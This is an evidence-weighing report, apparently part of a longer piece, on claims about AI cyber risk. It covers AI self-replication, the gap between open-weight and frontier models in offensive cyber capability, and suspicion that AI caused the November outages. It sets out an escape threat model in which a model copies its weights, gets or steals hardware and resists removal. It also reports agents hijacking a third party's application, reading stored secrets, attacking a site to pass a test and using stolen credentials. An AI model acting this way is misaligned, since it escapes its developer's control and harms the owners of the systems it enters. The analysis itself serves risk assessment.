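Defenders would find a swarm harder to stop if its model could copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told Gulf News that an AI system could find a way to run on a cloud provider's hardware, then spread by hacking more machines or getting hold of money. The developer could no longer turn it off, and the people paying for the hardware might not know it was there.

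For this to work, the model would have to attempt it and obtain a copy of its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would also need hardware powerful enough to run them, a way to pay for that hardware or steal access to it, and a way to keep running after somebody noticed.

AISI has tested component skills for self-replication separately, in simplified environments. Models' success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI cautioned that these results do not show that a model could replicate itself under real conditions. A model can also score well on average while failing a component it needs. For example, a model that always passed three of five necessary components and never passed the other two would score 60% but could not replicate itself.

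Later events provide evidence on some of the components. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a third party's application to use as a base, and some read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's research servers. But the models seem to have kept running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop the agents by shutting down its tests. The agents attacked Hugging Face to pass a test rather than to survive. Amazon's decoys later caught agents that used stolen credentials to pay for more AI use. This is part of what a self-sustaining model would need to do, but attackers had set those agents to work.

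Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so nobody has to steal them, and AISI points out that a developer can't withdraw them after release. Such a model is outside its developer's control from the first day, but it runs only because people choose to run it. It goes beyond the evidence to claim that a model could keep itself running when people want it to stop.

Researchers could test this claim in an isolated environment with realistic identity checks, bills and administrators. The claim would gain strong support if a model started a working copy of itself and kept it running for weeks while the administrators tried to remove it. If newer models passed nearly every component test but still failed this one, the claim would be much less credible.

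### Astra-level skill in open models during 2027

Haigh's forecast is more modest and is supported by measurements. Help Net Security quotes him as saying that open-weight models lag the frontier by 4–6 months, so cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's "will likely become available in open models during 2027". AISI's published estimate of the gap is 4–7 months.

AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by testing an open model, finding an earlier closed model with similar results and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, lagged by four months on single-skill tasks and nearly seven months on The Last Ones. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

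GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. With a gap of four to seven months, an open model would arrive between January and April 2027, and with a ten-month gap it would arrive in July. The NCSC's forecast leaves plenty of room for error, since an open model could arrive almost 16 months after GPT-6 Astra and still appear in 2027.

The forecast assumes that the gap between open and closed models, measured before a large jump in capability, will stay about the same after it. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warns that its result is "not predictive" of whether open models will make the same jumps as those two. The forecast also assumes that developers will keep publishing the weights of their best models.

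AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026. According to CAISI (2026), K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3's average is close to the 16 steps of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier, so this early result fits AISI's estimate.

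K3 did worse at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, it failed to use any of the 41 flaws to run its own code, while the most capable models did so with an average of 20. The US models had their system-level safeguards off. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

Later estimates vary with the test. Alexander Barry of Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, is 6–7 months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The testing company Vals found a smaller difference on simulated company networks. DeepSeek's model completed 73% of the tasks and OpenAI's restricted cyber model completed 81%, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*.

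In November, the security firm A Security found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat the closed models it tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek's model found 93% of the vulnerabilities that A Security had planted in web applications built for the test, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. But A Security gave each model the same 100 leads to follow. The Astra models had no such help on Zero Energy, so DeepSeek's result is poor evidence that an open model could match them there.

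If Haigh is right, attackers will have Astra-level skill without having to bypass a developer's safeguards. Sabin reports that, according to Jacob Klein of Anthropic, attackers have already switched to open models in a number of cases after running into Claude's safeguards. Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

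If an open model completes Zero Energy before the end of 2027, on a budget similar to the Astra models', that would largely confirm Haigh's forecast. If strong open models keep appearing but none can do this, the forecast was probably wrong. Mythos Preview allows an earlier test, because AISI reported its results in April 2026. If the gap is holding, an open model should match those results on The Last Ones by about November. K3 hadn't done so in July.

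### AI as the cause of the November outages

The last claim, which is about the present, also goes beyond the evidence. In November 2026, several American companies and government agencies suffered major outages within a week. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact believed superintelligence could be responsible, according to IBTimes UK, but Mullin was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks.

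PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment* and Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) give these causes:

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email and other office services worldwide | A bug introduced in July |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The network behind US air traffic, halting departures for over four hours | A router replacement |
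| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Transactions | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | The App Store and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A network for classified messages | Failure during scheduled maintenance |

United Airlines and Marriott also had outages that week but gave less detail.

T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared cause, such as a common supplier, an update or AI (Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026)). The researcher Rohit Krishnan found that the week was probably the worst run of outages since August 2013, according to TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026). But if weeks this bad happen by chance about once in 13 years, we would expect about one since then. Outages can also have a common cause other than an attacker,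 for example when many organisations hurry to fix the same flaw.

AI may have contributed to the NSA's outage by helping to find flaws faster than people could safely fix them. AI tools had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations rushed to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, blamed the outage on this patching, according to Head Topics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott*. An outage caused this way would not require an AI agent to break into anything.

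The claim of an AI attack needs evidence that an intruder got into the failed systems and was an AI agent. Neither the companies nor the officials have reported any. Microsoft denied that AI or agents had caused its outage. Sunnucks reports in *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware* that a supplier of AI technology to the FAA also denied causing the halt to flights.

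The denials don't fully settle the matter, because most come from organisations with reputations to protect. Bri Frost of the security firm Cloud Range told Sunnucks that such statements usually come out before the investigation has finished. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, thought it "very unlikely" that a common agent was behind the outages but would not rule it out.

The FBI's ARTEX alert, dated the same day as the halt to flights, probably made the suspicion more believable. The alert is good evidence that attackers were using AI agents at the time. But the known ARTEX campaigns mostly aimed to steal credentials and data rather than shut down services, and nobody has published a link between them and these outages.

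Investigators could support the claim by finding unauthorised logins or commands in one of the failed systems and records showing that an agent was responsible. For the FAA outage, the best evidence against the claim would be a report that engineers had reproduced the failure with the same router and no intruder.
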